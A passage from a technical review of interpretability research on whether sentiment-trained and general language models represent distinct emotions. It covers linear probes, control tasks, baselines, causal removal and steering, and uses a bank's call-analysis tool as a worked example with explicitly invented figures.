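Very few studies have trained a model only on sentiment and then tested it for emotion. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) came closest in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*. They trained a network from scratch on 433 million tweets to predict whether each had contained a positive or a negative emoji. They then replaced the output layer and trained only the new layer on small sets of emotion labels, a test very similar to a probe. For comparison, they did the same with a network that had learned to predict which of 64 emojis a tweet contained, and trained another network on each small set of labels alone.

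The first three rows of the table give average F1 scores and the last gives accuracy.

| Test | Small set of labels only | Positive or negative emojis | 64 emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven emotions in personal accounts | .32 | .40 | .56 |
| Four combinations of valence and arousal in tweets | .43 | .55 | .61 |
| Three emotions in headlines | .21 | .32 | .36 |
| Sentiment of tweets | .62 | .86 | .87 |

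The personal accounts are the most informative test, because joy is the only positive emotion among the seven. Suppose that the seven emotions are equally common, and that a model detects sentiment perfectly but has to guess among the six negative emotions. It would get an F1 score of 1 for joy and 1/6 for each of the others, so its average would be

(1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = .29

The network trained on positive and negative emojis scored .40 even though its sentiment judgements were imperfect, so its frozen layers must have carried some information that separates negative emotions from each other. This is the best direct evidence for Premise 1 from a text model trained only for sentiment.

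The evidence is still limited. Felbo and colleagues did not report how well the network distinguished anger from sadness, and some of the negative emotions may differ in how unpleasant they are. They also did not test a frozen network with random weights, which might have scored well above .29 because people use different words to describe shame and fear. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether sentiment training taught the network anything about emotion or only preserved differences already present in the texts.

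The table also shows that training on a coarse label can leave a model much worse at recognising emotions. The two emoji networks were almost equally good at sentiment, but the one trained on 64 emojis was much better at recognising emotions in the personal accounts. A vendor's accuracy figures for sentiment would therefore be a poor guide to how much emotional information its encoder carries.

Other studies have used sentiment training as preparation for emotion recognition, usually with good results. Kratzwald, Ilić and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for affective computing*, trained a network on sentiment, replaced its output layer, then tuned it for emotion. This approach consistently beat older machine learning methods across six datasets. *SentiBERT* (2020) added phrase-level sentiment training to BERT and outperformed its competitors on two emotion tasks. Nguyen-Thé, Bilodeau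 and Rockemann (2021), in *Leveraging Sentiment Analysis Knowledge to Solve Emotion Detection Tasks*, combined small add-on modules that drew on sentiment tasks, and achieved the best results at the time on a large emotion dataset using only text.

*Do Stochastic Parrots have Feelings Too?* (2023) fine-tuned a model on sentiment before fine-tuning it on emotion, and found the extra step "not particularly helpful". But the final task was to detect machine-written text, so the result is weak evidence about whether sentiment training helps a model recognise emotions.

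These studies suggest that a sentiment model is a good starting point for an emotion model. They are weaker evidence about what the sentiment model already represents, because training on emotion labels can change the encoder as well as reveal what is in it. Part of any improvement may also come from separating joy from everything else.

Starting from a trained network should help most when labels are scarce. Song and Shmatikov retrained their Yelp network to identify authors, using 2 percent as much data as in the original training, and it was 5.6 points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same data. With 4 to 10 percent as much data, the advantage varied irregularly between 0.3 and 8.5 points. If the same holds for emotion, a sentiment encoder would help when emotion labels are few, but by an amount that is hard to predict.

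### What to expect from three kinds of model

The three explanations lead to different predictions about where a probe should find the difference between anger and sadness.

| Model | Inheritance | Usefulness | Incomplete merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch on sentiment | None | Separate emotional cues in the early and middle layers | Some separation in the last layer, less after long training |
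| Encoder fine-tuned for sentiment | Strong in the lower and middle layers, weaker at the top | Changes mainly in the top layers | Considerable separation after short training |
| Large general model prompted for sentiment | Strong | Little, because there is no separate sentiment training | Sentiment labels have merged nothing |

The amount and variety of training data should matter a great deal for the small model. Felbo and colleagues' network learned from hundreds of millions of tweets, but in a few thousand calls, many emotional expressions would appear too rarely for a model to learn what they have in common. The model's last layer might still separate angry calls from sad ones by their vocabulary, but a probe trained on one bank's calls might then fail on another's.

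How the vendor fine-tuned an encoder should matter more than which sentiment labels it used. If the vendor froze the encoder and trained only the output layer, the encoder contains the same emotional information it had after pretraining. If the vendor trained the whole network for many passes, the representations of anger and sadness are most likely to have merged in the top layer.

Prompting a model for the sentiment of a call does not change its weights, so its representations of the caller's words should carry about as much emotional information as they would for any other question. The representation from which it produces the answer may carry less, because at that point the model only has to choose between "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

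Researchers can also probe the encoder before and after fine-tuning it for sentiment. If the probe separates anger from sadness no better afterwards, what the encoder inherited from pretraining is enough to explain the result. If the probe does better, sentiment training has probably added something, although it may only have made an existing distinction easier for a simple probe to read.

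## What a probe can and cannot show

Probe scores can be compared before and after sentiment training, but a score is hard to interpret on its own. If a probe on the bank's encoder correctly identifies whether a negative caller is angry, sad or afraid 66 percent of the time, the model may recognise emotions, but the probe could also have reached that score in several other ways. Researchers have developed controls for most of these, but mainly by probing general language models for grammar, so their methods are more relevant to sentiment models than their results are.

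### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the encoder without changing it and stores the representation h of each one. A linear probe, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) define it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, has the same form as the output layer of a sentiment classifier, but its table of weights, A, has one row for each emotion:

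P(E | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

With three emotions and 768 numbers in h, the probe has 2,307 adjustable values. The researcher fits them to the training texts, then counts how often the probe's most probable emotion is correct on texts left out of training.

A successful probe is a working emotion classifier built on the vendor's encoder. It shows that anyone with the same labels and access to h could build one, but claims about what the encoder does by itself need more evidence.

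As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model and its training data. The researcher also has to choose a layer and a way to combine the representations of individual words. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, compared layers, six ways of combining words and twelve kinds of classifier on three general Llama models, using 6,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts for six emotions. With so many combinations, some will do well by luck, so a researcher should use one set of texts to choose the best combination and report its accuracy on another set.

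### Probes that learn the task themselves

A flexible probe with plenty of training data can learn a task that has nothing to do with how the encoder organises information. Hewitt and Liang tested for this with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word kept wherever it appeared. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

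| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

These figures come from ELMo, a general language model. The more flexible probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task but more than 21 points higher on the random task, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

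One objection is that the probe may not be the cause of a high control score. A word's representation usually contains its identity, so even random tags are in a sense decodable from it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probing method that had looked very selective on another test scored 74 percent on random tags, and questioned the assumption that only the probe could be responsible.

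Control tasks are also harder to design for whole texts, as Belinkov notes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) used the simple alternative of shuffling the labels, retraining the probe and averaging over ten repetitions. A probe trained on emotion labels shuffled among calls should score at about chance on new calls. A higher score would probably mean that some calls were in both the training and test sets. That is worth checking, but it reveals little about what the probe has learned from the real labels.

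A better control targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed general language models at successive points in a chain of reasoning, where position alone helped to predict the label. One of its controls gave every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe could predict the labels only from position. For the bank, the equivalent would be to assign each caller one random emotion label for all their calls. If a probe could learn those labels, it could identify callers, and its success with real emotions might come partly from having learned which callers tend to be angry. Putting each caller's calls in only one of the two sets prevents this.

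Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard a probe has to work as well as how often it is right. They imagine that Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version, she sends a small first block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to shorten the next block, train again on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ texts in the first block, the total is

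L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | h)

where the sum covers the later texts and p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. With three emotions, each label in the first block costs 1.58 bits. A later label costs only 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9. The total is small if the probe learns the emotions from few examples.

This measure can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers predicted random tags more accurately (96.3 percent) than real parts of speech (93.7 percent). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The measure also suits the bank's case. If the worry is that a vendor could turn a sentiment tool into an emotion tool with a few labelled examples, the number of examples a probe needs matters as much as its final accuracy.

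### What the words already reveal

When a caller says "I'm furious", a program that only counts words can label the transcript correctly, so a probe's success on such transcripts is weak evidence that the encoder has done anything useful. A researcher can check how much the words reveal by training a classifier on word counts alone and comparing its accuracy with the probe's. For a voice model, the equivalent baseline would use simple measurements such as loudness, pitch and pace.

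*False Sense of Security* (2025) used a baseline of this kind to examine probes that detect harmful requests to general language models. The probes were almost perfect on familiar datasets but much worse on new ones, which suggested that they had learned surface patterns. An emotion probe could fail in the same way. If the angry calls in its training data are mostly about charges and the sad ones mostly about deaths, it may learn to recognise the topic rather than the emotion. Testing it on a call from a widow who is angry about a charge would help reveal this.

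By the data-processing inequality, h can't contain more information about emotion than the text does, so a sufficiently good classifier should never do better with h than with the text. Comparing the two still makes sense because probing measures the information that a certain kind of classifier can use, and an encoder can make that information much easier to use without adding any. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the decrypted version but isn't useful to an ordinary reader.

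Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can still mislead. Suppose that word counts identify the obvious cases of anger, while h has lost some of those but identifies the subtle ones. The two might have the same accuracy even though h contributes something new. Hewitt and colleagues therefore train one probe on the baseline B together with h, and another on B alone:

gain = accuracy(B, h) − accuracy(B)

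A positive gain means that h helps to identify emotions that the probe could not identify from the word counts alone.

If the gain is zero, emotion may still be decodable from h, but it would be just as decodable from the transcript. Anyone who wanted an emotion detector could build one without the vendor's encoder, which makes it harder to object to the encoder in particular.

### Emotion or only valence

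Even in a same-valence comparison, a probe might be detecting only how unpleasant each text is. This is a serious concern because valence seems especially easy to decode. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) applied Voita and Titov's method to three general language models in four languages. They consistently found valence easier to recover than arousal.

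A researcher can deal with this by using human ratings of valence and arousal as the baseline B. Another control would shuffle emotion labels only among texts with the same valence rating. If 60 percent of the texts rated very unpleasant are angry and 40 percent are sad, shuffling keeps those proportions, so a probe can still learn that such texts are more often angry, but nothing more about emotion. The difference between its accuracy and that of a probe trained on the true labels then measures what h reveals about emotion beyond valence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* similarly shuffled labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels did better than those trained on shuffled labels in all 50 comparisons at the main layers, so position could not explain all of their success.

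### Decodable but unused

A probe can succeed even if the model had no reason to learn the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe could still tell past from present 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent when the training data included both tenses.

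Most of this ability seems to have come from the pretrained representations of individual words that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network with random representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In another experiment, which used strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter they had inserted at random, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this irrelevant information.

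A researcher could run a similar experiment for sentiment by training one model on data in which every negative text is angry, and another on data with the usual mixture of negative emotions. If a probe separated anger from sadness equally well in both models, that would show the sentiment task did not require the distinction.

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers remove it from the model's internal representations and see whether the model's answers change. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

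| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing random directions | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could read both properties well, but removing information about phrases did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used that information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, so the result applies only to the part of the model after the removal.

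When Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions from their Qwen2.5 models, some of those directions also separated positive emotions from negative ones. A researcher could avoid that problem by training the probes only on negative texts, but this version could miss a model that does use emotion. In the earlier example, the encoder computes a for signs of anger and g for signs of grief, and the output layer scores negativity as a + g. An angry text might have a = 3 and g = 0, and a sad one a = 0 and g = 3. A probe separates them by a − g. Removing that direction gives both texts a = 1.5 and g = 1.5, which still add up to 3, so the model's answers don't change even though it had detected anger and grief separately and used both.

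Setting a to zero would be a better test. The angry text would then score 0 for negativity, while the sad text would still score 3. Setting g to zero would do the opposite. If a real sentiment model behaved like this, that would be good evidence that it was using signs of anger to reach the answer "negative".

It is hard to find anything in a real model that plays the role of *a*, and a probe's weights are an unreliable guide. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma 2, a general language model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's representations into thousands of simpler features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". Removing features on both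 lists changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features only on the first list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

Other recent work on general models has found similar results. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could often decode a word's category from Qwen3 14B, but changing the directions it had found had little effect on the words the model predicted. None of these studies examined emotion, so they don't show that sentiment models ignore it, but they are a reason to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

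Information can also be decodable while making up very little of a representation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual probing method by trying to reconstruct a model's representations from known properties of the input. They fine-tuned a speech model to identify speakers. In its top layers, a normal probe could still recognise speech sounds with reasonable accuracy, but information about those sounds added almost nothing to the reconstruction. Information about anger and sadness might make up just as little of a sentiment model's representations, though that may still be enough for someone who wants to detect them.

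### When a probe fails

Suppose two numbers in h have the same sign when a caller is angry and opposite signs when the caller is sad. A linear probe can't detect this difference, because neither number is informative by itself, but a small neural network could. A probe can also fail because it had too few labelled texts, because the researcher chose the wrong layer, or because averaging over all the words in a long call obscured the one angry sentence.

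A more flexible probe solves only some of these problems, and its success is harder to interpret. On a second grammatical task, Hewitt and Liang raised accuracy from 89.0 to 93.9 percent with a more flexible probe, but selectivity fell from 6.6 to 1.9 points. A vendor will therefore find it difficult to show that its encoder carries no information about emotion. Even if many kinds of probe fail on every layer, somebody else may still find one that works.

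In tests of whether a model uses a property, negative results can be more informative than positive ones. Ravichander and colleagues point out that if a model does its job just as well after a researcher suppresses the property, it did not need it. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have damaged something else.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the bank's text encoder can distinguish anger, sadness and fear. All figures here are invented. She collects negative calls on similar subjects, with equal numbers for each emotion, and makes sure no caller appears in both the training and test sets. She trains a linear classifier on each of the following and tests it on 1,500 new calls.

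| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 33% |
| Untrained encoder with random weights | 45% |
| Word counts | 58% |
| Pretrained encoder | 74% |
| Same encoder after sentiment fine-tuning | 66% |
| Same encoder after emotion fine-tuning | 82% |

The sentiment encoder scores 66 percent, so a probe can decode the three emotions from it. It also beats word counts by 8 points, which suggests that the emotions are easier to decode from the encoder than from the words alone. The untrained encoder beats guessing because even random weights preserve some information about the words. The last figure shows that the labels are consistent enough for a classifier to reach at least 82 percent, so noisy labels don't explain why the sentiment encoder reaches only 66.

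The ability appears to be inherited, because the encoder scored 74 percent before it had seen any sentiment labels. Sentiment training then lowered the score by 8 points. With 1,500 test calls, the sampling error on each score is about 1.2 points, so the choice of calls is unlikely to explain the drop. She should still repeat the fine-tuning several times, because results also vary between training runs.

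How much the encoder lost depends on the baseline. During sentiment training, its advantage over word counts fell by half, from 16 points to 8, while its advantage over guessing fell by about a fifth, from 41 points to 33. The encoder may not have lost the information, however. Mosbach and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can change a probe's accuracy by altering how much attention the model pays to each word, without removing knowledge. If a more flexible probe scored the same before and after fine-tuning, the information would still be there but harder to read.

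As another control, the researcher can train a copy of the original encoder on labels unrelated to emotion, such as which product each call is about, using as many examples as in the sentiment training. The number of examples matters because *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022) found that fine-tuning on large datasets changes probe scores much more than fine-tuning on small ones. The table compares the original example with two imaginary cases in which sentiment training does teach the encoder something. Word counts score 58 percent in all three.

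| Probe accuracy (invented) | Inherited and partly lost | Learned by a pretrained encoder | Learned from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sentiment training | 74% | 60% | 45% |
| After training on unrelated labels | 65% | 59% | 47% |
| After sentiment training | 66% | 71% | 66% |

In the middle case, the pretrained encoder scores barely better than word counts. Its score rises by 11 points after sentiment training but not after training on product labels, so something about the sentiment labels must have helped. In the last case, the encoder starts with random weights, so its final score of 66 percent is evidence that sentiment training taught it to separate emotions. The same score in the original example is not evidence of this, so the score after training is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

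Sentiment training may still have contributed something even if the score falls. If training on product labels had reduced the score more, from 74 to 55 percent, the sentiment labels would appear to have preserved some of the information the encoder already held. If the score rises instead, a more flexible probe could again help check whether the information is new or just easier to read.

### Evidence for three claims

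The scores in the original example support the claim that emotion is decodable and count against the claim that sentiment training taught it. They don't show whether the model uses the emotion information, and each of these three claims needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Emotion is decodable | A probe beats guessing at telling apart emotions with the same sentiment label, on new callers and subjects, and does better than valence and arousal ratings allow |
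| Sentiment training taught the model the distinction | The probe does better after sentiment training than before it, and better than after equal training on unrelated labels |
| The model uses emotion to judge sentiment | Removing signs of anger changes the sentiment answers for angry texts much more than for sad ones, and more than random changes of the same size do |

The word-count baseline is needed to show that the encoder makes emotion easier to read than the transcript does. The first claim can be made without it, because emotion that is obvious from the words is still decodable.

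The claims also require different kinds of access. Anyone who can collect the encoder's representations can test whether emotion can be decoded from them. To find out whether sentiment training was responsible, a researcher also needs the encoder as it was before that training. Testing whether the model uses emotion requires changing its representations while it runs. A customer who receives only three labels from the vendor cannot do this.

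## What has been found inside text models

Nearly all measurements of emotion inside text models come from general language models, which were trained on broad text rather than sentiment labels. These measurements show which emotional distinctions a sentiment product built on a general model could start with, but not what a model learns from sentiment labels.

### From a sentiment neuron to emotion vectors

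The earliest discoveries were about sentiment. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to generate reviews and found a single unit that tracked sentiment, the "sentiment neuron". *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) describes later work which found that emotional content involves many neurons. Tigges and colleagues (2023) found that transformers represent sentiment along a single direction. A direction is a list of weights w, and the number w · h measures how far a representation h lies along it. Positive texts lie towards one end and negative texts towards the other.

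The sentiment direction gave only limited control over the models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports that a team including some of the same researchers tried in 2024 to shift a model's valence along such a direction and succeeded 53.5 percent of the time. Along a single sentiment direction, anger and sadness can also differ only in how negative they are.

Recent studies therefore look for a separate direction for each emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, which makes more than 200,000 stories in all. The vector for an emotion e is

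v_e = (average h over stories about e) − (average h over all emotions)

They also removed the directions in which emotionally neutral text varies most. The dot product v_e · h then measures how strongly a new text activates the model's concept of that emotion. This method doesn't require training a classifier, but the vectors may still reflect tendencies of the model that generated the stories.

### How much of the difference is valence

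Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Claude, the first component accounted for 26 percent of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and roughly matched arousal. Valence is therefore the largest single difference between the emotion vectors, but most of their variance lies in other directions.

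The 26 percent is a share of the variance between emotion averages, not of all the variance in h. It also depends on which emotion words were chosen, and some of the remaining variance may come from quirks of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the pattern surprising, and expect that a much simpler model of word meanings might show it too.

Two other teams found a similar valence axis in smaller general models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the story experiment on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GoEmotions comments instead of stories and measured how each emotion's average differed from the neutral average. The table shows how closely the components matched ratings of valence and arousal.

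| Model | Valence, first component | Arousal, another component |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .81 | .66 |
| Apertus-8B | .76 | .45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | .83 | .41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .89 | .54 |

The figures for Apertus and Gemma are the highest across all layers and both sets of stories. The Llama figures use the model's own ratings of emotion words, while the others use human ratings.

Arousal is harder to find. When van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus, neither model's correlation with arousal exceeded .21. Sun and colleagues raised theirs to .87 by combining several components, but fitted that combination to only 27 emotions. When they applied the resulting directions to 44,728 separate words, the correlation with human ratings was .71 for valence and .23 for arousal. Single words give little indication of arousal, so the .23 may understate what the model represents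 in longer texts.

Researchers also disagree about which dimension ranks second, after valence. Reichman and colleagues studied versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, using neutral sentences that a language model had rewritten to express emotions. In Llama, the second component had fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, which they thought resembled a lack of control. Arousal appeared only in the fourth component. If their reading is right, the second component could help separate fear from anger, which differ in how much control a person feels. But its two ends also differ in pleasantness, so it may partly reflect valence.

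Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, seem to give valence a smaller role. They measured how widely the differences between emotions spread over separate directions, using the participation ratio

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one direction. The ratio is 1 if a single direction accounts for everything. In Gemma 2 9B it was about 17, for 20 emotions. But Choi and Weber defined the distance between two emotions as a probe's accuracy at telling them apart. If every pair were equally easy to tell apart, the ratio would be 19, the maximum for 20 emotions. The high ratio therefore mainly shows that the probes separated most pairs about equally well, and it doesn't rule out a strong valence axis. Choi and Weber did find a prominent first axis in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers.

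### Telling anger, sadness and fear apart

The accuracy of Choi and Weber's probes is more useful here than the participation ratio. They trained a separate probe for each pair of emotions, and in Gemma the average accuracy was above 90 percent in every layer. Twenty emotions make 190 pairs. However those emotions divide among the positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral groups of GoEmotions, at least 55 pairs must fall within a group. A probe that could read only the group would have to guess on those pairs, so its average accuracy would be at most

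(55 × 0.5 + 135 × 1) / 190 = 0.86

The probes on Gemma must therefore have separated at least some emotions within a group. But their task was easier than it would be for a probe on the bank's tool, because Choi and Weber prompted Gemma to name the emotion in each comment and trained the probes only on the comments it labelled correctly, about 19 percent of the total.

Zhang and Zhong tested seven categories at once, anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral, in seven general Qwen3 and Llama models. On a balanced test set, their small neural-network probes were right between 72 and 81 percent of the time. Suppose a probe recognised every joyful, surprised and neutral text but could only tell that the others were negative. It would be right 4 times in 7, or 57 percent of the time. Even if the best probe made no mistakes on the first three categories, its accuracy on the four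 negative emotions must have been at least

(7 × 0.806 − 3) / 4 = 0.66

compared with 0.25 for guessing among them. This is some of the clearest evidence that general models distinguish emotions with the same sentiment label.

Some of that accuracy may come from how Zhang and Zhong made their dataset. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, assigned all the labels, so the probes learned to predict a model's labels rather than people's. Qwen3-32B also wrote or rewrote 77 percent of the texts labelled fear but only 42 percent of those labelled anger, so a probe could partly separate the two by detecting machine-written prose. A probe could also use length, since sad texts had a median of 27 words and surprised texts had a median of 12.

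In every model that Zhang and Zhong plotted, anger and disgust overlapped almost completely, while fear lay near sadness. If the same is true of the encoder in the bank's tool, a probe would identify the furious caller more easily than it would distinguish the widow from the frightened customer.

In Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors for anger, hostility and frustration formed one cluster and those for sadness, grief and melancholy formed another. They also wrote 12 prompts that each suggest an emotion without naming it. Three of them describe a colleague taking credit for the user's work, the death of the user's dog, and someone breaking into the user's home. The vectors for anger, sadness and fear mostly responded to the matching prompts. The three situations resemble those of the bank's three callers, but 12 prompts are too few to show how often the vectors would match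 the right emotion.

*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) derived a vector for each emotion and tested it on pairs of texts, one expressing that emotion and one expressing any other. The vector was correct if it scored the first text higher. This test is easy to overinterpret because a vector that captured only valence would still be correct more than half the time. For a negative emotion, such a vector would be correct whenever the other text was happy or surprised, and half the time otherwise. If the other emotions are equally common, that gives 70 percent for six emotions and 75 percent for the tweets, where disgust was missing. The table compares these figures with the results from the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

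| | Descriptions of events | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Valence alone (calculated) | 70% | 75% |
| Anger | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| Fear | 92.0% | 72.5% |
| Sadness | 96.5% | 74.5% |

On the descriptions of events, all three vectors captured much more than valence. On tweets, valence alone could explain the accuracy for fear and sadness. Vectors from a set of machine-written texts were slightly more accurate on the tweets, at 77.5 percent for fear and 79 percent for sadness. An emotion may therefore be easy to recognise in one kind of writing but hard in another, so a vendor would need to test its tool on real calls.

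### Emotional words and emotional situations

Much of what these probes detect may be vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, Di Palma and colleagues got their best result for six emotions, 87 percent, from the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words. The probe received the average, highest and lowest values over all the words in a tweet. A classifier that counted words might do almost as well, but Di Palma and colleagues did not compare their probes with one, using prompting and fine-tuned models instead.

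The probes were much more accurate than prompting. When Di Palma and colleagues asked the same Llama model to name the emotion, it was right at most 56 percent of the time, even when they let it reason first. As with the models that Iyer and colleagues tested, the representations contained more information about emotion than the answers did, though some of the extra information may just reflect which words were in the text.

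Maheswaran and Desarkar hid the emotion words in one version of the event descriptions. When Llama 3.1 8B was not instructed to identify the emotion, the accuracy of a linear probe on its last layers fell from about 72 percent on the full texts to about 65 percent on the version with hidden words. Emotion words clearly help, but the model can also represent emotions that a text only implies.

In a more precise test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message from a user who says she feels great after taking Tylenol and wants more. They raised it from 1,000 milligrams to 8,000, which is life-threatening. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In the later layers, the vector for "terrified" responded more strongly to the higher dose, although the user still said she felt great. A word count couldn't explain this, because the words were the same.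 The vector was responding to the danger, not to fear the user expressed, so it could also respond to a cheerful caller who says something frightening, even if she isn't afraid.

Claude's early layers also gave similar scores to feeling an emotion and not feeling it, and only later layers distinguished the two. A probe on an early layer might therefore classify "I'm not angry" as anger, even if it scored well on ordinary texts.

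### Why researchers disagree about layers

Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in the first layers and sentiment in the middle ones. Zhang and Zhong instead found that emotion was clearest in the middle or later layers. In Qwen3-4B, their probes' accuracy rose from 14 percent at the start to 80 percent three-quarters of the way through the model. In Llama 3.2 3B, it peaked at 78 percent halfway through.

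Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens (words or pieces of words) the researchers used. Zhang and Zhong used only the representation of the last token. Before the first layer, that representation contains no information from the rest of the text, so a score of 14 percent, no better than guessing, doesn't show that the words are uninformative. When Di Palma and colleagues used only the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, their best score fell from 87 to 69 percent and came from a slightly later layer instead of the first.

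Maheswaran and Desarkar show that the prompt also matters. Without an instruction, their probes' accuracy on tweets reached 57 percent in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and fell to 54 percent by the end. When they asked the model to identify the emotion, accuracy rose to 81 percent in the later layers. The longer of their prompts also included examples, and they checked that the improvement wasn't due to length alone. A model apparently keeps information about emotion when its answer depends on it, but can otherwise replace it with other information.

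When a sentiment tool prompts a general model, emotion is related to the answer "negative", but the model doesn't need to name it. The model's later layers might therefore preserve more emotional information than if it had no instruction, but less than if it were prompted to name the emotion. This is a guess, because Maheswaran and Desarkar didn't prompt for sentiment.

Different models can also process the same information at different depths. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the main axis matched valence best in Gemma's early layers and much less after that. In Apertus, the match was near zero in the first half of the network and strong later. The arrangement of emotions in Gemma stayed similar even where the match dropped, which suggests that the model still represented valence, but no longer along its main axis. An inspector who probed only one fixed layer, or only its main axis,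 could easily miss information that another test would find.

### Whether emotions lie along straight directions

Most of these methods assume that emotions correspond to straight directions in the representation, an assumption that works well in practice. On the six-emotion dataset, a linear probe was among the best classifiers Di Palma and colleagues tested for the smallest and largest Llama models.

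Choi and Weber argue that straight lines don't fully describe how their models represent emotions. The emotions form something like a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions growing more intense along the two arms. A method that follows the curve gave a better one-dimensional map than one that assumes straight lines, but with more dimensions the two did about equally well, so Choi and Weber describe the curvature as modest.

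A regulator can still start with a linear probe, because a curved arrangement of 20 emotions can allow a straight boundary between any two of them, and Choi and Weber's own probes were linear. Their result is a reason to try a flexible probe if a linear one fails, but it doesn't cast doubt on a linear probe that succeeds on new data.

The studies disagree more seriously about how many directions represent emotion. Sun and colleagues describe a two-dimensional plane of valence and arousal in which emotions form a rough circle. But they chose the two axes by fitting them to ratings of valence and arousal, so their plane doesn't show that the model uses only two dimensions. If it did, anger and fear would be hard to separate. Reichman and colleagues describe a "low-dimensional" emotion space with 50 dimensions. In the basic version of Llama 3.1, restricting probes to those 50 dimensions lowered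 average accuracy across their emotion datasets only from 42 to 39 percent. A vendor would have to remove far more than one or two directions to be confident of removing emotion.

### What happens when researchers change an emotion

To test whether a model uses an emotion vector, researchers add a multiple of it to the representation as the model runs:

h′ = h + αv_e

Steering adds α times an emotion's vector to a model's representations. A positive α strengthens the emotion and a negative one weakens it. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude while it chose between pairs of activities, then used its choices to rank the activities with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the vector for "blissful" to the representations of some activities raised their Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. But valence alone could explain this result, since the pleasant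 emotion raised the scores and the unpleasant one lowered them.

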